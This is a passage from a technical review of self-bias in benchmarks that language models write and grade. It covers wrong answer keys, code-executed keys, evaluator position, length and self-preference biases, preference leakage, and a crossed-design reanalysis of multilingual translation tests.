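advantage = share of wrong keys × (how often the generator repeats its wrong answer − how often the rival gives that answer)

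Here that is 12.3 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 6.15 points. A key is wrong because the generator got the question wrong, so the wrongly keyed questions come from the generator's weak spots. Correcting the keys puts the rival ahead by 3.7 points, rather than level with the generator.

If the other six reference models were all such rivals, the generator's relative score would be 1.07. Equally rated models would score 1 on the human test, so the generator's self-bias would be 0.07, about two-thirds of what Yuan and colleagues measured in mathematics. Wrong answer keys can plausibly produce an effect of that size.

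The result depends heavily on how often rivals make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time.

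If the rival errs on half of the wrongly keyed questions, those rates mean it matches the wrong key 21% or 30% of the time, close to the invented 20%. But questions the generator gets wrong are probably hard for the rival too. If the rival errs on 70% of them and agrees with the generator in 60% of those cases, it matches the wrong key 42% of the time, and the generator's advantage falls to 3.4 points.

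Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more similar errors. As models improve, a wrong answer key may therefore increasingly benefit all the leading models alike, which inflates their scores without changing their order. Models from the same company also agreed more often than others when wrong, by 2 to 7 percentage points on average. But two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, so a test written by one of them could favour the other almost as much as it favours its author.

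Yuan and colleagues add a proof that models agree with their own keys more than with one another's. Let *pᵢ(y)* be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question, and suppose that the model draws both its key and its later answer independently from this distribution. It then matches its own key with probability Σ *pᵢ(y)*², summed over the possible answers. Averaged over *T* models, this exceeds the chance of matching the key of a randomly chosen model by

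(1 / 2*T*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (*pᵢ(y)* − *pⱼ(y)*)²

A sum of squares cannot be negative. This one is zero only if all the models answer with the same probabilities, and the advantage grows as the models differ more.

The theorem concerns the average, so an individual generator can still score below a rival on its own questions. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, it matches its own key 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time, while a rival that always answers A matches that key 60% of the time. A generator can also fail to answer questions it wrote. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for one another and sometimes failed to solve their own.

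If wrong answer keys are the main cause, weaker generators should show more self-bias. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an earlier finding that smaller models favour data they generated and larger ones do not. But larger models don't always write more accurate keys. o3-mini judged 91.2% of GPT-4o mini's keys correct, compared with 89.3% of the larger GPT-4o's.

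### Keys that come from running code

A model that generates programming problems can get the expected answers by running code. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages that DeepSeek models wrote without human help. DeepSeek-V3 turned a piece of real code into a working solution and proposed inputs to test it on. A program ran the solution on those inputs and recorded the outputs, which became the answer key. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the problem that the code was supposed to solve.

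Two other DeepSeek models filtered the results. A small one attempted each problem ten times, and the team discarded the problems it solved every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then looked for tests that did not match the problem description. The team used only DeepSeek models so that no other company's models would benefit. They hoped that removing the problems the small model always solved would offset any advantage to DeepSeek's own models.

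To check, they tracked five models' scores through the process on a sample of 3,600 problems. Each score is the percentage of problems the model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy problems | After DeepSeek-R1's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| o3 | 46.4 | 28.1 | 34.9 |
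| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9 | 17.1 | 22.0 |

DeepSeek-R1's check raised the scores of two rival reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by about 7 points each, and raised the score of DeepSeek-V3, the generator, by 5.9 points. Chou and colleagues conclude that their process may favour DeepSeek models but that the effect is minimal.

This is fair for the filters. Filtering slightly lowered DeepSeek-V3's score relative to the average of the five models, from 1.01 to 0.98 and then 0.97. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most points from its own check, 7.5, but its lead over the two rivals there is under a point.

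However, any generator self-bias would enter when DeepSeek-V3 writes the problems, before the comparison starts, so it would already be in the first column of scores. There, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scores slightly higher than o3, which is. This might reflect an advantage from writing the problems, or it might be how the two models compare on problems of this sort. Distinguishing these explanations would require a human-written test of similar content. Chou and colleagues have only one of the two relative scores in the definition above.

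Running the code guarantees that the recorded output is what the solution produces, but not that the problem description asks for that output. Six annotators, who could see DeepSeek-R1's comments, judged 87.6% of the problems they checked to be valid. The remaining 12.4% is close to the share of wrong answer keys in the mathematics tests, but here the most common fault was an incomplete description. Some tests called a function whose name the description never gave, which would make almost any model fail. Others required a particular response to an unusual input that the description didn't mention. The generator might have an advantage on these, because it would tend to make the same unstated choice again.

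So I would expect keys from running code to reduce self-bias without abolishing it.

 Two later benchmarks compare generators directly, and they point in somewhat different directions.

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 write code-completion problems from the same instructions. They ran the code to check it, and two human reviewers examined each problem. Nine newer models then took the resulting 1,800-item test, about a third of which came from each generator. A regression used a model's general ability, the generator, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the answer to predict whether the model would pass an item. It also included a term for whether the model and the generator came from the same family. In effect, that term measures whether Claude models, for example, do better on Claude's items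 than their ability and the items' difficulty would predict. The method needs no human-written benchmark, so models that have memorised one cannot distort the result.

The same-family term was small and not statistically significant. The three generators' items also ranked the nine models similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91, though a model could still move two places at that level of correlation. No model took a test it had written, so the result covers only bias towards models of the same family, which should be weaker than bias towards the generator itself.

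*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 750 tasks that involve using online tools. A model from one of several families first completed each task on real servers, and the answer key records what its successful run achieved. The 17 models whose families had written tasks scored an average of 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks, but the difference varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 completed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, while GPT-5.4 mini completed 52.2% and 24.0%. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 19 points worse on their own families' tasks.

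These are raw scores, which, unlike relative scores, don't account for task difficulty, and GLM's tasks may be easy for every model. GLM-5.1's overall score of 50.3% implies that its family wrote about 115 of the 750 tasks, which is too many for a gap of 25 points to be luck. The other models' scores on those 115 tasks would show whether GLM-5.1 has a real advantage. Kamiński and colleagues instead removed each model's own-family tasks from its score, which moved GLM-5.1 from second place to third and left the ranking otherwise almost unchanged. But the other models' scores still include GLM's tasks, so if those tasks are easy, the correction lowers GLM-5.1's score too much relative to the others.

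Their scoring method also shows how an answer key from a successful run can still favour its author. The software replays recorded server responses so that every agent faces the same conditions. An agent that makes a call unlike any in the original run gets an error, so an entirely new route to the goal counts as a failure. An agent that works like the author is more likely to stay on the recorded route. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the passes the software gave one model but with only 74% of the software's verdicts overall, which suggests that the software fails many valid solutions.

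Outside programming and tool use, the evidence is mixed. *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, found no advantage for GPT-5.1, which scored 35.5% on its own questions and 36.7% and 36.0% on questions by two other models. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports same-family advantages near zero for four families of generators. It also reports that none of them came first on its own test, but this proves little, since a weak model can gain five points from writing a test and still come last. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) did find bias in tests of search engines where models had written the queries, the relevance labels or both.

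These results are consistent with the idea that self-bias shrinks when something other than the generator determines the correct answer. They don't establish it, because the studies also differ in subject, in the age of the models and in how they measure self-bias. A direct test would have the same generators write the same kind of questions with and without independently checked answer keys, and compare both versions with a human-written test.

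Some developers already avoid using the generator to write the answer key. In *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand first-person video, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates, and both the correct answers and the wrong options come from human annotations. This leaves Gemini little room to introduce wrong keys or a distinctive style. The developers also use Gemini to filter the questions, removing any that it and at least one of three other models can answer without seeing the video. This could put Gemini at a slight disadvantage, because the filter removes questions that Gemini can guess but keeps some that only other models can.

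Checking answer keys cannot reduce self-bias in a test that has no key. In Xu and colleagues' translation tests, the generator writes only the text to be translated, so any self-bias it introduces must come from the text's wording or subject matter.

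## Evaluators that favour some answers over equally good ones

When a test has no answer key, an evaluator has to judge how good each answer is. The evaluator is biased if it consistently grades one kind of answer above another of equal quality. To study this bias separately from faults in the questions, researchers keep the questions fixed and compare only the grades. It is difficult to establish that two answers are equally good, and much of the dispute about whether models favour their own work is about how to do it.

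### Position, length and language

Position bias is the easiest bias to detect, because researchers don't have to judge which answer is better. They show the evaluator two answers, then swap the order and ask again. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

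Results in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how often newer models change their choice when the two answers swap places. The study had 20 models compare answers of nearly equal quality in both orders. For pairs written by models other than the evaluator, it designated one answer as the target and recorded how often the evaluator chose it both times. Either answer could be the target, so doubling this rate gives roughly the share of pairs on which the evaluator chose the same answer both times. By that calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its choice on about 16% of pairs, Grok 4 Fast on 33% and the small Llama 3.2 3B on almost 99%. Position should matter most when the answers are this close in quality, so the rates on ordinary pairs are probably lower.

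If a developer randomises the order of the answers, position bias mostly adds random error. Length bias still helps whichever models write the most. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of the four evaluators it compared. But people also tend to prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reason. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators graded longer answers higher, but that this association almost disappeared after controlling for human grades of the same answers.

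Model evaluators seem to rely on length more than people do when they rate something related to it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of how verbose a response was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This is only indirect evidence about grading, because verbosity is a trait rather than a measure of quality.

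The language of an answer can also affect an evaluator's choice. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that one evaluator, M-Prometheus-14B, was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether evaluators favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They then gave each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. In one test the model had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to pick the one it had written.

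All three models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 picked out its own with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of the other two models. Recognition was much weaker when the models saw one summary at a time. In that test, GPT-4 gave an average chance of 4% that it had written its own summaries and 20% that it had written Llama 2's.

To test whether recognising their own summaries leads models to prefer them, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries labelled with the right choice. After training on 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. The relationship also held when models were trained on one news source and tested on another. Versions trained on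 unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries or counting vowels, showed the same relationship.

Some of the added self-preference may be a habit carried over from training. The model learned to pick its own summary from a pair and output its label, and the preference test used the same kind of pair and the same kind of output. The control tasks don't rule this out, because none of them trained a model to pick its own summary. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference.

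The researchers also labelled each summary with its author. On one of the two news sources, swapping the labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each prefer the summary labelled as its own. The labels made no clear difference on the other source, or for Llama 2 on either source.

### Preference for familiar text

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a different explanation: models prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*:

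perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ* )

Here *N* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*, given the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower values mean more predictable text.

A model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Wataoka and Takahashi found that models graded low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the model had written it. If they are right, an evaluator can favour its own answers without recognising them, and it should favour another model's answer just as much if that answer is equally predictable.

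Perplexity doesn't explain every such preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated with the evaluator's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9 to 16% of the variation. English answers also kept their advantage over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

### Perhaps the answers really are better

Both explanations assume that there is a bias to explain. A strong model may simply prefer its own answers because they are better.

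Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule this out with 900 human comparisons. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was considerably stronger. This difference is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because if every GPT-4 summary were slightly better, inconsistent human raters might choose it 57% of the time, while a perfect evaluator would choose it every time.

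*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The main analysis kept only the questions where just one of the two answers was right.

Most self-preference was justified. When the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answers to disputed mathematics problems, they were right about 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. In the other two subjects, the figures were between 81% and 89%. But when the largest Qwen model was wrong and its rival was right, the Qwen model still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge.

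These results are compatible. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 disputed problems and chooses its own answer on 90 of those 95. If it also chooses its own answer on four of the five problems it got wrong, it favours its own answer 80% of the time when it is wrong, but is still right in 90 of the 94 cases where it chooses its own answer.

### How much self-preference survives

A model that gets a problem wrong may well find the wrong answer convincing, whoever gives it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies, including those of Chen and Panickssery. Wherever the evaluator's own answer was the worse of the two, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. They then calculated:

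excess = chance of voting for its own worse answer − chance of voting for another model's worse answer

This table gives some of their results, in percentage points.

| Evaluator | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4 | 23.3 |
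| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 39.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude from 37,448 comparisons that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the control. An evaluator that chooses at random will vote for its own worse answer half the time, and the method counts all of those votes as self-preference. The 10.4% figure therefore partly reflects how crude the original measure was.

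In percentage points, which are more informative, the simple average across the 54 reported combinations of model and task falls from about 40 to about 3. The excess is still statistically significant in 28 of the 54. It is often largest in the most capable models tested, though some of those figures come from only 20 to 60 questions. On news summaries, the task used in the first recognition experiments, the excess is negative for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

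So the effect is small on average, but it can reach about 20 points for a strong evaluator on questions it got wrong. The control may also remove too much. If the replacement answer comes from a closely related model, the subtraction removes any favouritism towards related models along with the effect of difficulty.

A small excess also doesn't mean that a model can safely grade itself. In an invented example, an evaluator and a rival each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator accepts every correct answer. It also accepts 60% of its own wrong answers, 55% of the rival's wrong answers to questions it got wrong itself, and 10% of the rival's other wrong answers. If half of the rival's 20 mistakes are on questions the evaluator got wrong, accepted mistakes add 12 points to the evaluator's score and 6.5 to the rival's. If the evaluator accepted its own wrong answers at the 55%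 rate, its advantage would fall only from 5.5 points to 4.5. The rest arises because the evaluator accepts more wrong answers on questions it got wrong, and those questions account for all of its own mistakes but only half of the rival's. Similarly, a generator's wrong answer keys come from questions it is bad at answering.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had evaluators judge whether computer code would pass particular tests, then ran the code to check. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and below 1 for one large Qwen model. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code. Its ratio may be so large because its own failures are likely to be on problems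 it had misunderstood, and the ratio doesn't compare failures on the same problems.

### Separating leniency from self-preference

Most open-ended answers can't be checked by running a program. *Play Favorites* therefore uses human grades as the measure of quality, and a regression to estimate what remains:

evaluator's grade = *a* + *δ* + *β* × human grade + *γ* (if the answer is its own) + *λ* (if it is a relative's) + *η* + error

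The constant *a* is common to all evaluators. *δ* is an evaluator's leniency towards all models, and *β* measures how closely its grades follow the human ones. *η* accounts for differences between criteria such as helpfulness and conciseness. *γ* is the bonus an evaluator gives its own answers, and *λ* is the bonus it gives answers from other models in its family.

If *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the evaluator gives different grades to two answers that both have a human grade of 0.5. The other model's answer gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the evaluator's own answer gets 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Without the human grades, a weak model with a large *γ* could look fair, because the bonus would offset the lower grades its worse answers get.

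Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to 5,364 answers by nine models, with three trained people grading each answer on each criterion. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B graded its own too harshly. The bonuses were small, around 0.02, and most average grades lay between 0.90 and 1. But the average grades of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02, so a bonus of this size could change which one ranked higher.

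The method depends on accurate human grades. Suppose an evaluator has no self-preference and grades true quality perfectly, and its own answers are 0.04 better on average. If noise makes up half the variation in human grades, both among its own answers and among the others, the regression corrects for only half of the true gap, and the other 0.02 appears as self-preference. Such noise makes strong models look biased towards themselves and weak ones look biased against themselves, which is roughly the pattern Spiliopoulou and colleagues found.

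It probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 also favoured itself despite being one of the weaker models. The main results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human grades with average grades from other companies' models.

### Recent models and authorship labels

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers with the authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight favoured their own answers, including the models whose answers ranked near the bottom.

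Part of the 1.22-place gap comes from the other evaluators favouring their own answers. When a model moves its own answer up by *x* places, the other seven answers fall by an average of *x*/7. If all eight models do this, the measured gap is *x* + *x*/7, so a gap of 1.22 means that each model raises its own answer by about 1.07 places, which is still a large effect in a ranking of eight. Because the comparison uses grades for the same answer, it rules out that models rank themselves highly only because they write better answers. It doesn't show that they recognise their own writing, because a model that gets a fact about a drug wrong will also favour an answer that repeats the mistake.

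Yang and colleagues found that eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine favoured those of other models. They paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a 10-point scale. For each evaluator, they took the rate at which it chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it chose the target answer in other models' pairs. The difference ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

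The subtraction doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. An evaluator that always chose the longer answer and always wrote the longest one would choose its own answer every time and the target half the time. It would therefore score +0.5 without any special preference for itself. For the same reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score might reflect a preference for some quality that its own answers lacked.

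In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that the selections contained none of the models' own wording. The models then graded their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten models graded their own selections higher on average.

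This apparent self-preference disappeared when Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each evaluator, leaving a difference of 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). That estimate excludes two evaluators that barely distinguished between selections. On each criterion, at least 81% of their grades were one of two neighbouring scores. With all ten evaluators included, the estimate was 0.18 points, but it was not significant in an analysis that let self-preference vary between evaluators.

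The models in Ansari's experiment may have favoured their own answers because those contained the models' wording and medical opinions, while these selections contained neither. This fits the familiarity explanation, but it also fits the possibility that models recognise their own prose.

Chae and colleagues then labelled selections as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten evaluators gave higher grades to selections labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points. Who had actually made the selection did not significantly affect the grade. For written research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall grade by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered the grade for feasibility.

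Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found that revealing the models' names reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. The two results need not conflict. A model can recognise itself by a name such as "Claude Opus 5" only if it knows that the name is its own, and the name's reputation may also affect its judgement. Hiding authorship is the safe course, particularly in systems where a model revises its own drafts and the instructions identify them as its own.

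Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't remove an evaluator's preference for the text itself. Yang and colleagues asked evaluators to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had shown a lot of it. The reduction was 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three.

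Asking the evaluator to reason before it decides has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced votes for the evaluator's own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the stricter control, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models sometimes became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on an instruction-following test. Reasoning may help an evaluator notice mistakes in any answer, which would lower Chen's measure without changing the evaluator's preference for its own answers over others'.

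### Relatives and models trained on the evaluator's output

Evaluators can favour related models as well as themselves, so never letting a model grade itself may not remove the bias. In *Play Favorites*, the GPT and Claude evaluators gave higher grades to other models in their families than the human grades justified, while the Llama and Mistral evaluators did not. Pombal and colleagues also found family preference, even where a program could check every criterion.

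Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and grade all the models' captions, including their own. After adjusting for how generously each model graded and the average grade its captions received, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some related models also favoured one another, which they tentatively attribute to shared components and overlapping training data. The adjusted scores measure how unusual a preference is, but not how many points it adds to a grade.

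Models from different companies can also be related in this way. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, and the new model may pick up the stronger model's phrasing, formatting and mistakes. An evaluator can then favour models trained on its own output, a bias that Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call *preference leakage* in a paper of that name. The familiarity explanation predicts this bias, since the evaluator should find the new model's answers easy to predict. The recognition explanation also predicts it, if the evaluator mistakes those answers for its own.

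Preference leakage could easily mislead a developer who is choosing training data. Suppose the developer trains one copy of a model on answers written by GPT and another on answers written by Claude, then asks GPT which copy is better. The first copy may win because it writes more like GPT, even if the second is more accurate. Neither copy is GPT, so banning models from grading themselves or other models from the same company wouldn't prevent this.

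Relatedness between models also complicates the measurement of self-preference, which relies on comparing the evaluator with supposedly unrelated models. If those models learned from the evaluator's output, the evaluator may favour them too, and the comparison will then understate how much it favours itself. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are now related to some degree through shared or copied training data, and they consider it an open question how to measure that relatedness.

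## Measuring the two biases separately and together

When one model both writes a test and grades it, generator self-bias and self-preference end up in the same score. Researchers can separate them with a *crossed design*, varying the generator and the evaluator independently and comparing the combinations. The table below gives invented figures for model A's lead, in points, over a rival of equal ability.

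| | Neutral grading | A grades |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral items | 0 | 3 |
| A writes the items | 2 | 7 |

If the two biases simply added up, A would lead by 5 points when it did both jobs. The extra 2 points are the *interaction*:

interaction = lead in both roles − lead as generator only − lead as evaluator only + lead in neither role

The last term matters when the models aren't equally good. If A were really 4 points better than the rival, every cell would rise by 4, and the formula would still give 11 − 6 − 7 + 4 = 2.

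When the interaction is positive, fixing one bias removes more points than that bias adds alone. Replacing A as the evaluator removes 5 of the 7 points, even though A's grading adds only 3 on neutral items. The interaction can also be negative, for example when A treats a wrong answer as right. As the generator, A puts that answer in the key, and as an evaluator without a key, it accepts that answer from itself. If A does both jobs, it still gets credit for the mistake only once.

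Interactions are hard to measure because the formula combines four noisy leads. With 2,000 separate items in each cell and scores around 70%, the standard error of the interaction is almost 3 points, which is larger than the interaction itself. Having both evaluators grade the same answers reduces this error considerably, because the random variation from sampling items then largely cancels.

### Three translators that set their own tests

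Xu and colleagues come close to this design. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, and from English into Bemba and Aymara.

The first condition measured the effect of the items alone. Each model wrote 200 texts per translation direction, all three models translated them, and MetricX, an automatic translation metric from Google, scored the translations. The second condition measured the effect of grading alone. It used 200 human-written texts per direction from FLORES-200, a standard translation test set, and each model graded all the translations from 1 to 6. In the third condition, each model both wrote the texts and graded the translations. No grader saw a reference translation.

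They then converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 for the best translation, and averaged the ranks over all the texts:

bias = model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other two models' tests

A model's "own test" is one that it wrote, graded or both, depending on the condition. Lower ranks are better, so a negative bias means a model favours itself. These are the average ranks for Bemba when each model both wrote and graded the test.

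| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Every model ranked first on its own test. Claude's bias is 1.17 − (1.64 + 1.93)/2, or about −0.62, so it ranked more than half a place higher on its own test than it did on average on the other models' tests.

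### Do the biases compound?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases compound, because each model favoured itself more when it both wrote the items and did the grading than when it only wrote the items. They also report the bias from grading alone, which allows a stricter check. The figures below are averages for translation into English.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
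|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the items | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades human-written items | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Sum of the two | −0.426 | −0.682 | −0.396 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Only Claude was more biased when it did both jobs than the sum of its two separate biases predicts. Gemini and GPT were less biased when they did both jobs than when they only graded human-written texts. Averaged over the three models, the bias was 0.37 ranks for both jobs together, compared with 0.35 for grading alone and 0.50 for the sum of the separate biases.

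A difference in languages probably doesn't explain this. The figures for both roles together are plain averages over the four languages, and Xu and colleagues also describe the other two rows as translation into English, which suggests they cover the same four. But some later experiments cover only Bemba and Aymara. If the grading figures did too, the comparable biases for both roles together would be −0.374, −0.259 and −0.617. Gemini's combined bias would then exceed its bias from grading alone, but Gemini and GPT would still fall short of the sum of their two separate biases. The paper elsewhere gives Gemini's bias from writing the items as −0.174 rather than −0.124, which would make its shortfall larger.

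The conditions differ in more than the models' roles, however, so the results don't show that the biases partly cancel. Xu and colleagues warn that the grading condition isn't directly comparable because it uses different texts. The items-only condition uses a different grader, MetricX, which may be unreliable in these languages. *IrokoBench* (2024) found that a similar metric built for African languages did not track human translations into Lingala, Twi and Wolof, which were missing from its base model's training data. Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, reports that handling a broad range of languages is still a major challenge. A metric that ranks translations partly at random pulls every measured bias towards zero. The effect of the items would then look too small, and adding a model as the grader would appear to compound the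 bias.

The rank scale could also hide compounding. Gemini already had an average rank of 1.00 on its own Bemba test, so more bias could not have improved its rank.

The missing experiment is to have each model grade translations of the texts that the other two wrote. It would need no new translations, because each direction already has 1,800 (three sets of 200 texts, each translated three times), each with one grade. Another 3,600 grades per direction would complete the crossed design on a single set of texts, and would show whether Claude really gains more from grading its own items than from grading other models' items.

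### Two rivals as the standard of truth

Xu and colleagues' formula treats the other two models' tests as the true measure of a translator's quality. Ties can distort the result whether or not those models are right. Without ties, the three average ranks on a test would add up to 6. For Bemba, they add up to 3.85 on Gemini's test, 4.63 on GPT's and 4.41 on Claude's, so tied translations evidently share the better rank, and Gemini's test produced the most ties. Gemini's test therefore gave all three models good ranks. GPT looks nearly unbiased on Bemba partly because it did almost as well on that test as on its own.

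*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) studies eleven vision-language models that graded one another's conversations. It subtracts from each grade the average that the evaluator gave and the average that the test taker received, then adds back the overall average. The remainder is favouritism towards particular models, plus noise. All eleven favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average, and the weakest model favoured itself by 12.9.

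Subtracting each test's average from the Bemba ranks before applying Xu and colleagues' formula changes Gemini's bias from −0.59 to about −0.39, GPT's from −0.20 to about −0.36, and the third model's from −0.62 to about −0.67. All three models still favour themselves, but GPT no longer looks much fairer than Gemini.

The rivals' self-preference also inflates the measured bias, as it did in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. It accounted for an eighth of the measured bias in that study, which had eight models. With only three models, it would account for a third if they all favour themselves equally.

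The formula also doesn't account for a model that rates itself accurately. If Gemini is the best translator from Bemba but the other models are too weak in the language to detect this, its correct rating of its own translations counts as bias. There is evidence that models misjudge stronger ones in this way. Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades others against its own answers overstates the accuracy of weaker models and understates that of stronger ones.

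Adding more models to the comparison helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine models was worth about two independent judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a large shared preference for model-written text and no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. Comparing the models only with one another would miss this shared preference and show almost no bias, which is fine for ranking them but misleading if the test also includes human translations.

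Xu and colleagues' three models agree fairly well when they rank other models' translations, which is strong evidence that they favour their own. On Bemba, all three put Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order, and the average ranks they gave each of these models differed by less than 0.3. This also means that a model may safely write and grade a test for other companies' models, provided that none of those models learned from its output.

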